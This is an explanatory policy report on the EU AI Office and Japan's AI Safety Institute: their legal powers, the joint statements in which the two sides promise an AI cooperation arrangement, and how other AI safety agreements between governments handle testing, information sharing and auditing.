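# How the EU AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute Could Coordinate Testing and Auditing

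## What are the EU AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute, and what can each do?

The European Union and Japan each have a public body that works on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, and Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is part of a government technology agency in Tokyo. Both date from early 2024 and work on methods for testing AI models, and they have been preparing to cooperate. In September 2025, *EU aims to strengthen cooperation with Japan on AI, digital regulations* (Sakamaki, 2025) reported that the AI Office was exploring an administrative arrangement with J-AISI. Such an arrangement is a written understanding between public authorities and is not normally legally binding.

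The AI Office is a regulator. It can require a company to hand over documents or give access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. J-AISI writes guidance, advises and studies how to test. It can ask a developer for access, but the developer can say no. Any plan for the two to test or audit together has to account for this difference in powers.

### Four kinds of check

The terms for checking an AI model refer to different kinds of checks, though people often use them interchangeably. A body can be good at one kind but have no authority to carry out another.

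An evaluation is a technical test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Like a car crash test, it produces measurements, and someone must separately judge whether the results are good enough. Red teaming is a type of evaluation in which the testers act as attackers.

An audit is a check, by someone other than the developer, of whether a developer or a system meets stated requirements, much as an outside accountant checks a company's books. AI auditors may use evaluations as evidence, but much of their work can be reading documents and asking who approved what. Conformity assessment is the legal procedure that shows a product meets the rules before it goes on sale. For example, a gas boiler manufacturer must complete one before selling the boiler in the EU.

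J-AISI works on evaluation and red teaming. The AI Office also does evaluation, and it decides whether companies have complied with the law, which is closer to an audit. Conformity assessment plays little part in supervising large AI models because EU law reserves it for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used as safety components in certain regulated products.

### The AI Office inside the Commission

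The AI Office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's department for digital policy, and has no legal existence apart from the Commission. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 92*).

Its central job is to supervise the providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many different tasks and fit into many products. Article 88 of the Act (SpringLex, *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*) gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise these providers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. A national authority in Paris or Berlin cannot enforce the providers' obligations itself, but it can ask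 the Commission to act. This is simpler for a foreign partner, which has one counterpart instead of 27.

Head counts for the EU AI Office vary with the date and with what each source includes. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff in six units. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) covers a parliamentary reply in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave a total of more than 140, with over 40 in the AI Safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36. Roughly 40 people therefore do the work closest to J-AISI's. The Regulation and Compliance unit handles the legal side, and the other four units mostly deal with research, innovation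 and the use of AI in fields such as robotics and health.

The European Commission wants to add more staff, with an estimated 40 or so enforcement posts over 2027, according to its recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The posts would be mainly in the AI Safety and the Regulation and Compliance units, and the Commission is seeking specialists in model evaluation, red teaming and auditing, among others. But the number depends on the EU budget, and the contracts run for one year at first and can last at most six. These conditions fit awkwardly with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act. Under its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the Office is to have "adequate resources" for enforcement, and the preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

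A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office and the national authorities. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser.

### What the AI Office can demand

The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Every provider must document certain information about its model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose what the Act calls systemic risks, must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, for instance from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A developer based in Tokyo that places such a model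 on the EU market has the same duties as one based in Paris.

Enforcement usually begins with a request for documents. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page (text as amended up to 27 July 2026), the Commission can request the documentation a provider must already keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it gives proper reasons.

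The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds on which the Office can test a model. The first is that the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to tell whether the provider complies. The second is to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, and for this the Article does not require the Office to try documents first. In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board, in which the member states sit. The Commission can then request access through an API, the interface by which software sends a model questions and receives answers, or by deeper means that include source code. It can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts.

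In the summer of 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how deep that access can go. It can include, among other things, a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change its state while it is running. Evaluators may get all the access the provider's own employees have, and more. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot track what the evaluators did. Few outside testers get terms like these from providers voluntarily.

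The same regulation requires the Commission to examine any ownership, management or staff that the independent experts share with a provider, and any contracts they have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper information security. The provider can object to an appointment if it gives reasons. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the date these rules entered into force, slightly later than the powers they govern.

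According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can make the request to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A worrying result from another organisation's laboratory would not meet that condition by itself, though it might well be a reason to start an evaluation. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

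The Act uses the word "request" throughout, but all of these requests are enforceable by fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds documents, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a requested measure. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €300 million for a company with €10 billion in yearly sales, and €15 million for any company with sales below €500 million.

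Before fining a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can act faster where there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to an infringement. In those cases, the implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

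So far the AI Office has mostly used its less coercive tools. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the first tool of choice, with formal powers available if dialogue is not enough. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November the Commission put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, asking how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same newsletter describes an open letter in which civil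 society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers call on the Commission to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not change these enforcement powers. The Commission's consolidated text marks no amendment to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. While the Omnibus was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposal's best-known element, a delay to the rules on high-risk systems, would not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

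The Office's authority over AI systems did grow. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot. The Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, with exceptions that include critical infrastructure and certain police and border uses. It also has sole responsibility for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation, dates these powers to 2 August 2026, the day enforcement against model providers began.

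The Office has some more forceful powers over systems than over models. Officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, and they can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. They can enter only premises in the Union, so the Office could not use this power to inspect an office in Tokyo. The Office also became responsible for the conformity assessment of high-risk systems in its charge where the law requires an outside assessor, but the Commission must delegate the assessments to notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries designate to assess products.

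Articles 91 to 93 therefore remain the relevant provisions if the AI Office and J-AISI want to examine the same large language model. The newer powers would apply if they examined a finished product, such as a chatbot from the company that built the model.

### Japan's AI Safety Institute

The Japanese government set up J-AISI in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry that works on software, digital skills and cybersecurity. The Cabinet Office coordinates a wider group of departments that support the institute, including those responsible for internal affairs and communications, foreign affairs, science and defence. This breadth helps J-AISI as an adviser because AI safety affects all of these departments, but none of them has given it regulatory powers.

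Sakamaki describes J-AISI's purpose as developing safety standards. In practice, it surveys methods of safety evaluation, writes voluntary guides for companies that build or use AI, including one on red teaming, and represents Japan in technical work with foreign institutes. J-AISI has been much smaller than the AI Office, with a few dozen people in its first two years. A fairer comparison is with the Office's AI Safety unit, which has about 40.

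Japan's AI Act of May 2025 did not change what kind of body J-AISI is, and gave it no power to inspect or penalise anyone. As its full title suggests, the Act is mostly about promoting the research, development and use of AI. Companies are expected to make an effort to cooperate with government policy. The government can look into cases where AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance and advice, but the Act contains no fines and creates no regulator.

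It does require the government to draw up an AI Basic Plan, the main statement of national AI policy, and the first one followed in December 2025. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, relaying the news agency Jiji Press, reported in June 2026 on a draft revision that promised more cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers on risks such as misuse. The drafters had in mind cyberattacks using models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the government planned to seek cabinet approval soon after a public consultation. Such a plan sets priorities for ministries but does not oblige developers to give anyone access to their models, so J-AISI still needs a developer's consent.

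As a result, a Tokyo developer with a general-purpose model on the European market can be fined for refusing a request from the EU AI Office, while J-AISI has to rely on the developer's voluntary cooperation even though it is in the same city.

Voluntary cooperation can achieve a lot, and the EU has relied on it too. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos, as Pisonero Hernández reported. Developers may also speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. If so, J-AISI's lack of powers is an advantage, and a close link with a regulator could weaken it, depending on what information the two may share. The AI Act's confidentiality rules affect what the European side may share.

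### The international network

The two bodies already meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), which brings together government bodies that test advanced AI or develop ways of testing it. Its founding members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and took the present name in December 2025. The new name drops "safety" and puts measurement first, which fairly describes what members with very different legal powers can do together. The AI Office takes part as one technical body among others, and its right to fine companies does not extend to the Network.

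### The two bodies compared

| | EU AI Office | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The EU AI Act and a Commission decision of January 2024; part of DG CONNECT | Government decision of February 2024; part of the IPA, with no enforcement role under Japan's 2025 AI Act |
| Powers | Request documents, evaluate models, request measures up to recall; the Commission can impose fines | None over companies; can invite them to cooperate |
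| Staff | More than 140 in all, about 40 of them in AI safety (2026) | A few dozen in its first two years |
| Who can be compelled | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based; providers of certain AI systems | Nobody |
| Main outputs | Compliance decisions, guidelines, codes of practice, evaluation tools and benchmarks | Guides on evaluation and red teaming, studies of test methods, technical work with foreign institutes |

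## What have the EU and Japan agreed so far?

The EU and Japan have agreed to make an arrangement on AI and have repeated that commitment for more than two years, but they do not appear to have signed one. Their ministers made the commitment in joint statements, which set out intentions and leave the terms to a later document. Until the two sides publish it, these statements are the best evidence of what it might cover.

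Most of the agreed wording comes from the Digital Partnership Council, a regular meeting between the European Commission and Japanese ministers. The EU and Japan signed their Digital Partnership in May 2022, and the council first met in July 2023, before either the AI Office or J-AISI existed. Japan's digital minister co-chairs it with representatives of two ministries. One of these, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, oversees J-AISI's parent agency.

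### The promise of April 2024

The plan for the EU AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) to work together first appeared in the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the second meeting* (2024), issued in Brussels on 30 April. The ministers welcomed the creation of the two bodies and committed to collaboration between them "on the basis of a future administrative arrangement". This is still the clearest official version of the plan because it names both partners, but it sets no date for the arrangement and does not describe what the two bodies would do together.

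The other AI commitments in the statement were modest. Both sides agreed to promote the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan launched in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. They also agreed to tell each other about their frameworks, including Japan's AI Guidelines for Business and the AI Pact, a Commission scheme in which companies volunteer to follow parts of the AI Act early.

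A slightly bolder version was circulating shortly before the meeting. Kroet, in *EU-Japan to cooperate on AI, data flows*, drew on minutes from a telecoms attachés' meeting, in which Japanese companies "are encouraged to participate in the AI Pact". In the final statement, the two sides promised only to share information about the Pact. This difference helps in tracing a later press claim about the arrangement.

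### How the wording changed

A year later in Tokyo, the ministers were "working towards signing an Administrative Arrangement for further cooperation on AI", according to the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the third meeting* (2025). The reference to signing sounds closer to a result, but the wording is vaguer. The ministers no longer named the AI Office or J-AISI, and "cooperation on AI" could also cover research funding or the use of AI in government. They probably meant the same project, since they kept the term "administrative arrangement", but the wording would also fit other signatories.

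The leaders' summit of 23 July 2025 added little. The main text, EU and Japan's *Japan-EU Summit 2025 Joint Statement* (2025), mentions artificial intelligence once, in a long list of fields in which cooperation is expanding. In the attachments, included in EU and Japan's *Joint statement following the EU-Japan Summit 2025* (2025), the leaders welcomed the results of the ministers' May meeting and promised to work towards compatible policies in areas such as data governance, AI and online platforms. They endorsed the planned arrangement indirectly, without mentioning it or either of the two bodies.

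That September, Michael McGrath, the European commissioner for justice, said in Tokyo that the AI Office was exploring an arrangement with J-AISI, Sakamaki reported. "Exploring" is weaker than "working towards signing", which the ministers had used four months earlier. But the verb may be the reporter's paraphrase, and digital policy is mainly another commissioner's job, so the wording doesn't establish that the plan had slipped. The remark is better evidence that the Commission still had these two bodies in mind.

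The most recent official wording is in the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), issued in Brussels on 5 May. The ministers now call the planned document a "Cooperation Arrangement" and give its subject as "AI research and innovation and AI safety". This was the first time they had explicitly tied it to safety. Research and innovation go well beyond J-AISI's work on guidance and test methods, so a Japanese ministry might sign instead of J-AISI, or alongside it. That is an inference from the scope, as the ministers again named no signatories.

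| Date | Source | Commitment | Bodies named | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2024 | EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council | Collaborate under a future administrative arrangement | AI Office and J-AISI | Not stated |
| 12 May 2025 | EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council | Work towards signing an Administrative Arrangement | None | "Further cooperation on AI" |
| 23 July 2025 | EU and Japan | Welcome the results of the May meeting | None | Compatible policies, among others on AI |
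| 17 September 2025 | Sakamaki, reporting McGrath | Explore an administrative arrangement | AI Office and J-AISI | Not stated |
| 5 May 2026 | EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council | Sign a Cooperation Arrangement | None | AI research and innovation, and AI safety |

In their 2026 statement, the ministers addressed regulation under a separate heading. They noted that the EU and Japanese AI Acts were both coming into operation and acknowledged the importance of closer cooperation "to enhance mutual understanding of governance frameworks". This commits them to learning about each other's rules, but not to enforcing them together. The ministers went further elsewhere in the statement. For example, they committed to cooperate on potential mutual recognition of each other's schemes for the security of internet-connected devices, but they made no such commitment on AI.

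### Had they already signed in May 2026?

In 2026, the EU and Japan reaffirmed that they would sign a Cooperation Arrangement on AI, but they had not yet signed it. The English text is ambiguous on this point. Both sides "reaffirmed their shared commitment" to promoting trustworthy AI "as well as signing a Cooperation Arrangement", which could be read to mean that they had just signed it. In the Japanese government's provisional translation, 日EUデジタルパートナーシップ閣僚級会合 (2026), the two sides reaffirm a shared commitment *to sign* the AI arrangement, whereas they welcome the fact that the parties *have signed* a separate arrangement on online platforms.

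Other accounts of the meeting agree. The EU-Japan Centre wrote that the two sides "committed to conclude" the arrangement. Pisonero Hernández's *EU and Japan seek to strengthen cooperation on data exchange, AI, semiconductors* described the meeting as paving the way for a future agreement on "AI safety and video games". This seems to combine two separate items. In the official statement, video games are a new topic for working-level information exchange, unrelated to the AI arrangement.

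A draft from 17 April suggests that nobody expected to sign the AI arrangement at the meeting. The draft, which the Council's secretariat sent to national delegations as the Council of the EU's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), already said that both sides "welcomed" the platform arrangement, although they did not sign it until 5 May. It was evidently written for the day of the meeting, yet it described the AI arrangement as something the two sides were still committed to concluding.

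The final version replaced the draft's "concluding" with "signing", the only change in the passage on AI. The two words probably meant the same thing to those involved, since the EU-Japan Centre went on using "conclude" after the meeting.

### The claim about "testing and auditing"

Two days after the July 2025 summit, a press report gave a more specific account of the plan. Guo (2025) wrote in *EU‑Japan AI accord fosters global standard setting* that leaders had pledged an arrangement between the AI Office and J-AISI "to enable joint work on testing and auditing and policy alignment". If that were right, the two sides would have settled the arrangement's main purpose.

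The words "testing" and "auditing" do not appear in any of the three statements that EU and Japanese ministers issued from 2024 to 2026, or in the leaders' July 2025 summit statement and its attachments. The leaders also made no explicit pledge about an arrangement between the EU AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute, either at the summit or in the ministers' statement they endorsed.

The phrase "testing and auditing" therefore comes from Guo's article, published by BTW Media, and not from any known official document. Guo attributes the pledge to "leaders" without citing a text, and the origin of the wording is unknown. Some of the article's other details fit the spring of 2024 better than the summer of 2025. Guo calls J-AISI "newly formed", though it was 17 months old, and reports that Japanese companies are now encouraged to join the AI Pact. None of the joint statements include that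 encouragement, but the minutes Kroet described before the April 2024 meeting did. Guo may have relied partly on older accounts of the plan, but that would not explain "testing and auditing", which does not appear in Kroet's report either.

The claim could still turn out to be partly true, although the EU and Japan have not publicly agreed to joint testing or auditing. It is reasonable to guess that the unpublished text covers joint testing, since testing is an obvious thing for these two bodies to do together and "AI safety" in the 2026 statement is broad enough to include it. Joint auditing is a weaker guess because J-AISI has no legal requirements to enforce.

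### No sign of a signature by December 2026

Web searches in English and Japanese found no evidence that the AI arrangement had been signed by 6 December 2026. This is good evidence but not proof that it was still unsigned, because a general search might miss a short notice on the website of J-AISI or a Japanese ministry. The statement of 5 May is the latest known official text that mentions the arrangement.

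A November 2026 survey by Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*, is consistent with this. It maps the EU's AI partnerships with twelve countries. Its summary of cooperation between governments lists the Digital Partnership as the channel through which EU institutions work with Japan on AI, and mentions no separate arrangement on AI safety. The survey adds only a little evidence, though, because a summary can leave things out.

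On 30 July 2026, the EU and Japan signed an agreement associating Japan with Horizon Europe, the EU's main research funding programme, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Signing of the Agreement for the Association of the Government of Japan* (2026). The ministers had said in May that this would speed up joint research, including on AI, so it could serve some of the "research and innovation" half of the planned arrangement. But it is a separate agreement about research funding, and it does not set up cooperation between the AI Office and J-AISI.

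J-AISI held its first joint technical workshop with South Korea's AI safety institute on 8 and 9 October 2026 (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). Thirty researchers and engineers took part, and the Korean side presented its work on red teaming multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. J-AISI and the AI Office meet through the Network but do not seem to have announced a similar two-way workshop.

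### Other arrangements signed in the meantime

The EU and Japan have finished several comparable documents since they first promised the one on AI. For example, in April 2024 they were also preparing an administrative arrangement on semiconductors, which they signed the following month. Under it, each side tells the other about its public subsidies to the industry.

The closest comparison to the planned AI document is an arrangement on competition in digital markets. In their May 2025 statement, the ministers described it in almost the same words as the AI document, saying they were "working towards signing an Administrative Arrangement" between the Japan Fair Trade Commission and two European Commission departments. The parties had signed it by 23 July, ten weeks later, and the leaders welcomed it at the summit as a "Cooperation Arrangement". By the following spring, the planned AI document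 had the same new title, so the name change is not unique to AI.

The platform arrangement followed on 5 May 2026 and covers the exchange of information on measures against illegal online content. The Japanese signatory, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, announced it in *Signing of a Cooperation Arrangement with the Directorate-General for Communications Networks* (2026). In their joint statement, the ministers described the two parties as acting "in their respective capacities as enforcers", a description that would not fit J-AISI.

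In April 2024, the AI plan was further along than either of these arrangements. The ministers had already committed to an administrative arrangement on AI, while on platforms they planned only to explore a regular channel for sharing information. Both arrangements have since overtaken the AI plan. DG CONNECT, the department that houses the AI Office, is a party to both, so it evidently has a format for such documents that Japanese authorities will sign.

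The EU and Japan do not explain in any of their joint statements why the AI arrangement has taken longer, and no documented reason is known from other sources. The ministers are next due to meet in Tokyo in 2027, but they need not wait until then, since the competition arrangement was ready for signature between two annual meetings.

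## What do agreements between AI safety bodies usually contain?

Agreements between AI safety bodies usually list a few subjects on which two governments intend to cooperate, such as sharing information, developing tests and doing research. Most leave the details for later, and very few mention auditing. The closest model for the planned EU-Japan arrangement is one that the EU signed with Singapore in November 2024. It is called an "Administrative Arrangement", the title EU and Japanese ministers first gave their own document, and it links the AI Office to an institute that, like J-AISI, is not a regulator.

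### The EU-Singapore arrangement

The EU and Singapore announced their arrangement on 20 November 2024, the day the Network opened its first meeting in San Francisco. Joseph Leong, permanent secretary of Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, signed for Singapore, and Roberto Viola, Director-General of DG CONNECT, signed for the EU, according to the ministry's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024).

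Neither AI safety body signed the EU-Singapore arrangement for itself. The arrangement covers DG CONNECT and the AI Office on the European side, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the Digital Trust Centre on Singapore's side. The Digital Trust Centre is a unit of Nanyang Technological University that serves as the country's AI safety institute. The AI Office could hardly have signed separately, since it is part of DG CONNECT. J-AISI does sign agreements in its own name, including memoranda of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026, as 春夏冬 reported. But if the EU follows the Singapore pattern, Viola's counterpart will be a senior official in a Japanese ministry.

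Information exchange is the broadest of the six areas of cooperation. It covers technologies, governance frameworks, technical tools, evaluations and research, and the two sides can invite universities, think tanks, companies and other government agencies to take part. In Japan, a similar clause could allow the National Institute of Informatics to join, which shares a researcher with one of J-AISI's benchmark projects.

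Joint testing is the area that matters most for the EU and Japan. The EU and Singapore plan to assess the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose AI models, including problems that arise once people are using them. The ministry's summary doesn't specify how many tests there would be, which models would be tested or how the testers would get access. The EU and Singapore could therefore begin with a small test of a public model, or run no tests at all.

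They also intend to develop tools and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and J-AISI is already building some for generative AI in Japan through a project called JAI-Trust. According to 春夏冬, its eight working groups deal with:

- bias
- risks from conversations with AI
- false information
- problems specific to particular fields
- jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards
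- information leaks
- AI agents
- security

Most of these subjects would interest the AI Office too, so the clause on benchmarks could probably go into an EU-Japan agreement with little change.

The remaining areas are standardisation, safety research and emerging trends. The ministry says little about standardisation except that it concerns general-purpose AI. The research would be on new ways to make AI systems safer and manage their risks, while the work on trends consists of exchanging views about where the technology is going. The two sides can add other subjects later, according to Connected Automated Driving's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). They could add auditing, which is not on the list so far.

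Neither side seems to have published the arrangement, so its terms on confidentiality, costs and withdrawal are unknown. An EU-Japan text might stay private too. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, refused to release its 2024 online safety arrangement with the Commission (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It argued that disclosure would damage relations with the Commission, make foreign officials less confident about entering such agreements and discourage frank discussion. It referred the requester to a Commission press release and a LinkedIn post instead.

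A year after signing their arrangement, the EU and Singapore reported little progress. In the EU-Singapore Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* (2025), ministers "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" the arrangement and said they would continue "exploring exchanges" on evaluating language models. Their examples were ALT-EDIC, a European consortium for language technologies, and SEA-LION, a family of Southeast Asian language models, neither of which is a safety institute. The ministers mentioned no joint test under the arrangement, so an agreement between the EU and Japan might not lead to testing quickly either.

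### How other pairs compare

The UK and the US made the most specific promise about testing. Michelle Donelan, then UK science and technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), states that the two institutes intended to carry out "at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model". Choosing a public model meant they would not have to negotiate special access with a developer first.

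The UK and US institutes also planned to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Contracts matter because an institute may have promised a company confidentiality in return for early access to a model, and a government cannot cancel that promise by signing a memorandum with another government.

Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed a memorandum with the UK on 25 May 2026. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists three aims: to share information and expertise, do joint research and support the Network. The research includes ways to measure and test risks, but the overview contains no commitment to test a model jointly. The memorandum also makes staff exchanges possible, according to ADS Advance's *UK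 and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* links the agreement to research on the rapid growth of AI's cybersecurity abilities.

The UK and Canada announced a partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes a new focus on standards, information sharing and technical cooperation. The two governments will send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the US, Australia and New Zealand. Neither the EU nor Japan belongs to the alliance, so the AI Office and J-AISI would need another secure route.

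The UK and Canada also want compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". Of the pairs compared here, they come closest to accepting each other's checks, but they have promised only to work on the standards. Recognising that a company follows good security practice is also easier than accepting a foreign auditor's finding that the company obeys the law.

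J-AISI's cooperation with South Korea's institute is less formal. At their workshop in October 2026, the Korean side described its policy research and model evaluations, and J-AISI presented practical projects in healthcare, robotics, data and conformity assessment. On the second day, the two institutes discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures. 春夏冬 noted that J-AISI's announcement mentioned no signed document and no plan for joint work, only a wish to lay the groundwork for continuing to share information.

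The table also includes a memorandum between Australia and Canada because it is the only one of these agreements known to be public in full. For the other signed agreements, "no mention" means that the item does not appear in official summaries or news reports, though it may appear in the unpublished text.

| Pair | Signatories | Joint testing | Information sharing | Staff exchange | Standards | Auditing | Confidentiality | Money | Published text |
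|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-Singapore, November 2024 | DG CONNECT; Singapore's digital ministry | Yes, on general-purpose models | Yes | No mention | Yes | No mention | No mention | No mention | Summary |
| UK-US, April 2024 | UK science secretary; US commerce secretary | At least one test of a public model | Yes | To explore | Yes, with other governments | No mention | Subject to laws and contracts | No mention | Summary |
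| UK-Australia, May 2026 | UK AI minister; Australian assistant minister | No mention | Yes | Possible | Best practice for testing | No mention | No mention | No mention | Summary |
| UK-Canada, renewed October 2026 | No mention | Coordinated evaluations, to explore | Yes | To explore | Yes | No mention | Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | No mention | Announcement |
| J-AISI-South Korea, October 2026 | No known agreement | None announced | Yes, at a workshop | None announced | None announced | None announced | No mention | No mention | None |
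| Australia-Canada, March 2026 | Industry departments | Joint projects on testing tools | Yes, except classified material | Yes | Yes | None | Detailed clause | Each side pays its own costs | Full |

### What a full text looks like

The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) contains the practical terms that the summaries leave out. The two departments gave themselves 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to agree on a workplan. If the EU and Singapore have no such deadline, that might help explain why they were still discussing implementation after a year.

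Australia and Canada cannot use the memorandum to share classified information, and they don't intend to exchange personal information. Each is expected to treat what it receives as confidential, subject to its own laws. But a department can pass information on without the other side's permission, though it has to try to give the other side reasonable notice and warn the recipient that the material is confidential. This is weak protection for information such as an unpublished flaw in a company's model, although the two sides can agree on stricter terms in a separate document.

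The other terms are routine. Each side covers its own costs, and neither has to commit new funding. The two sides coordinate before announcing joint activities and handle intellectual property in separate contracts. Either can leave with six months' notice. An EU-Japan arrangement could adopt most of these terms without much difficulty.

Auditing is absent here as well. Because the full text is available, this is firmer evidence than an omission from a press release. Auditing is probably missing because most AI safety institutes, like J-AISI, have no requirements to audit against. They can agree on how to measure a model's ability to write malicious software without agreeing on how much of that ability the law should permit. The EU does have legal requirements for general-purpose models, yet its published list of subjects for cooperation with Singapore also includes testing and evaluation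 but not auditing.

### What the EU and Japan have already put on paper

An arrangement between the EU and Japan does mention auditing, but it concerns competition in digital markets. The Japan Fair Trade Commission signed it with DG CONNECT and the European Commission's competition department on 23 July 2025, according to *Cooperation Arrangement between the Japan Fair Trade Commission and the European Commission* (Mission of Japan to the EU, 2025). It deals with two laws on large technology companies, the EU's Digital Markets Act and a Japanese act on smartphone software.

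Under the agreement, as summarised by the law firm Mayer Brown in *Cooperation between competition authorities in digital markets* (2025), the authorities will share experience of applying the two laws, of their investigative tools and procedures, and of ways to collect and interpret market intelligence, such as "technical auditing". They therefore plan to discuss how to audit, which falls well short of auditing a company together.

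They signed this arrangement two days before Guo's article reported a plan for joint work on AI "testing and auditing". Guo may have mixed up the two arrangements, but nothing confirms this.

The competition arrangement is a better guide to working methods than the Singapore summary. Mayer Brown lists regular and ad hoc meetings, discussions between technical experts and joint training courses. Joint studies, coordinated research and temporary staff transfers are also possible. All of these would suit the AI Office and J-AISI, and J-AISI would not need legal powers to take part.

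According to Mayer Brown, the cooperation excludes confidential information, particularly business secrets and material from ongoing investigations, unless the relevant parties expressly consent. The Japanese mission adds that the authorities will exchange information only as far as the law allows. The Fair Trade Commission's memorandum with the CMA, the UK's competition authority, is more open. It describes sharing confidential information "where appropriate and practicable" as a common interest, so the Japanese authority does not object to such sharing on principle.

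DG CONNECT's arrangement with Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, signed on 5 May 2026, is narrower. The ministry lists three subjects for information exchange: the transparency of online platforms' content moderation, the transparency reports platforms must publish, and the systems people use to report illegal content. The exchange is meant to help each side enforce its own law, the EU's Digital Services Act or Japan's Information Distribution Platform Act. Viola signed for the EU and Imagawa, a Japanese vice-minister, for the ministry.

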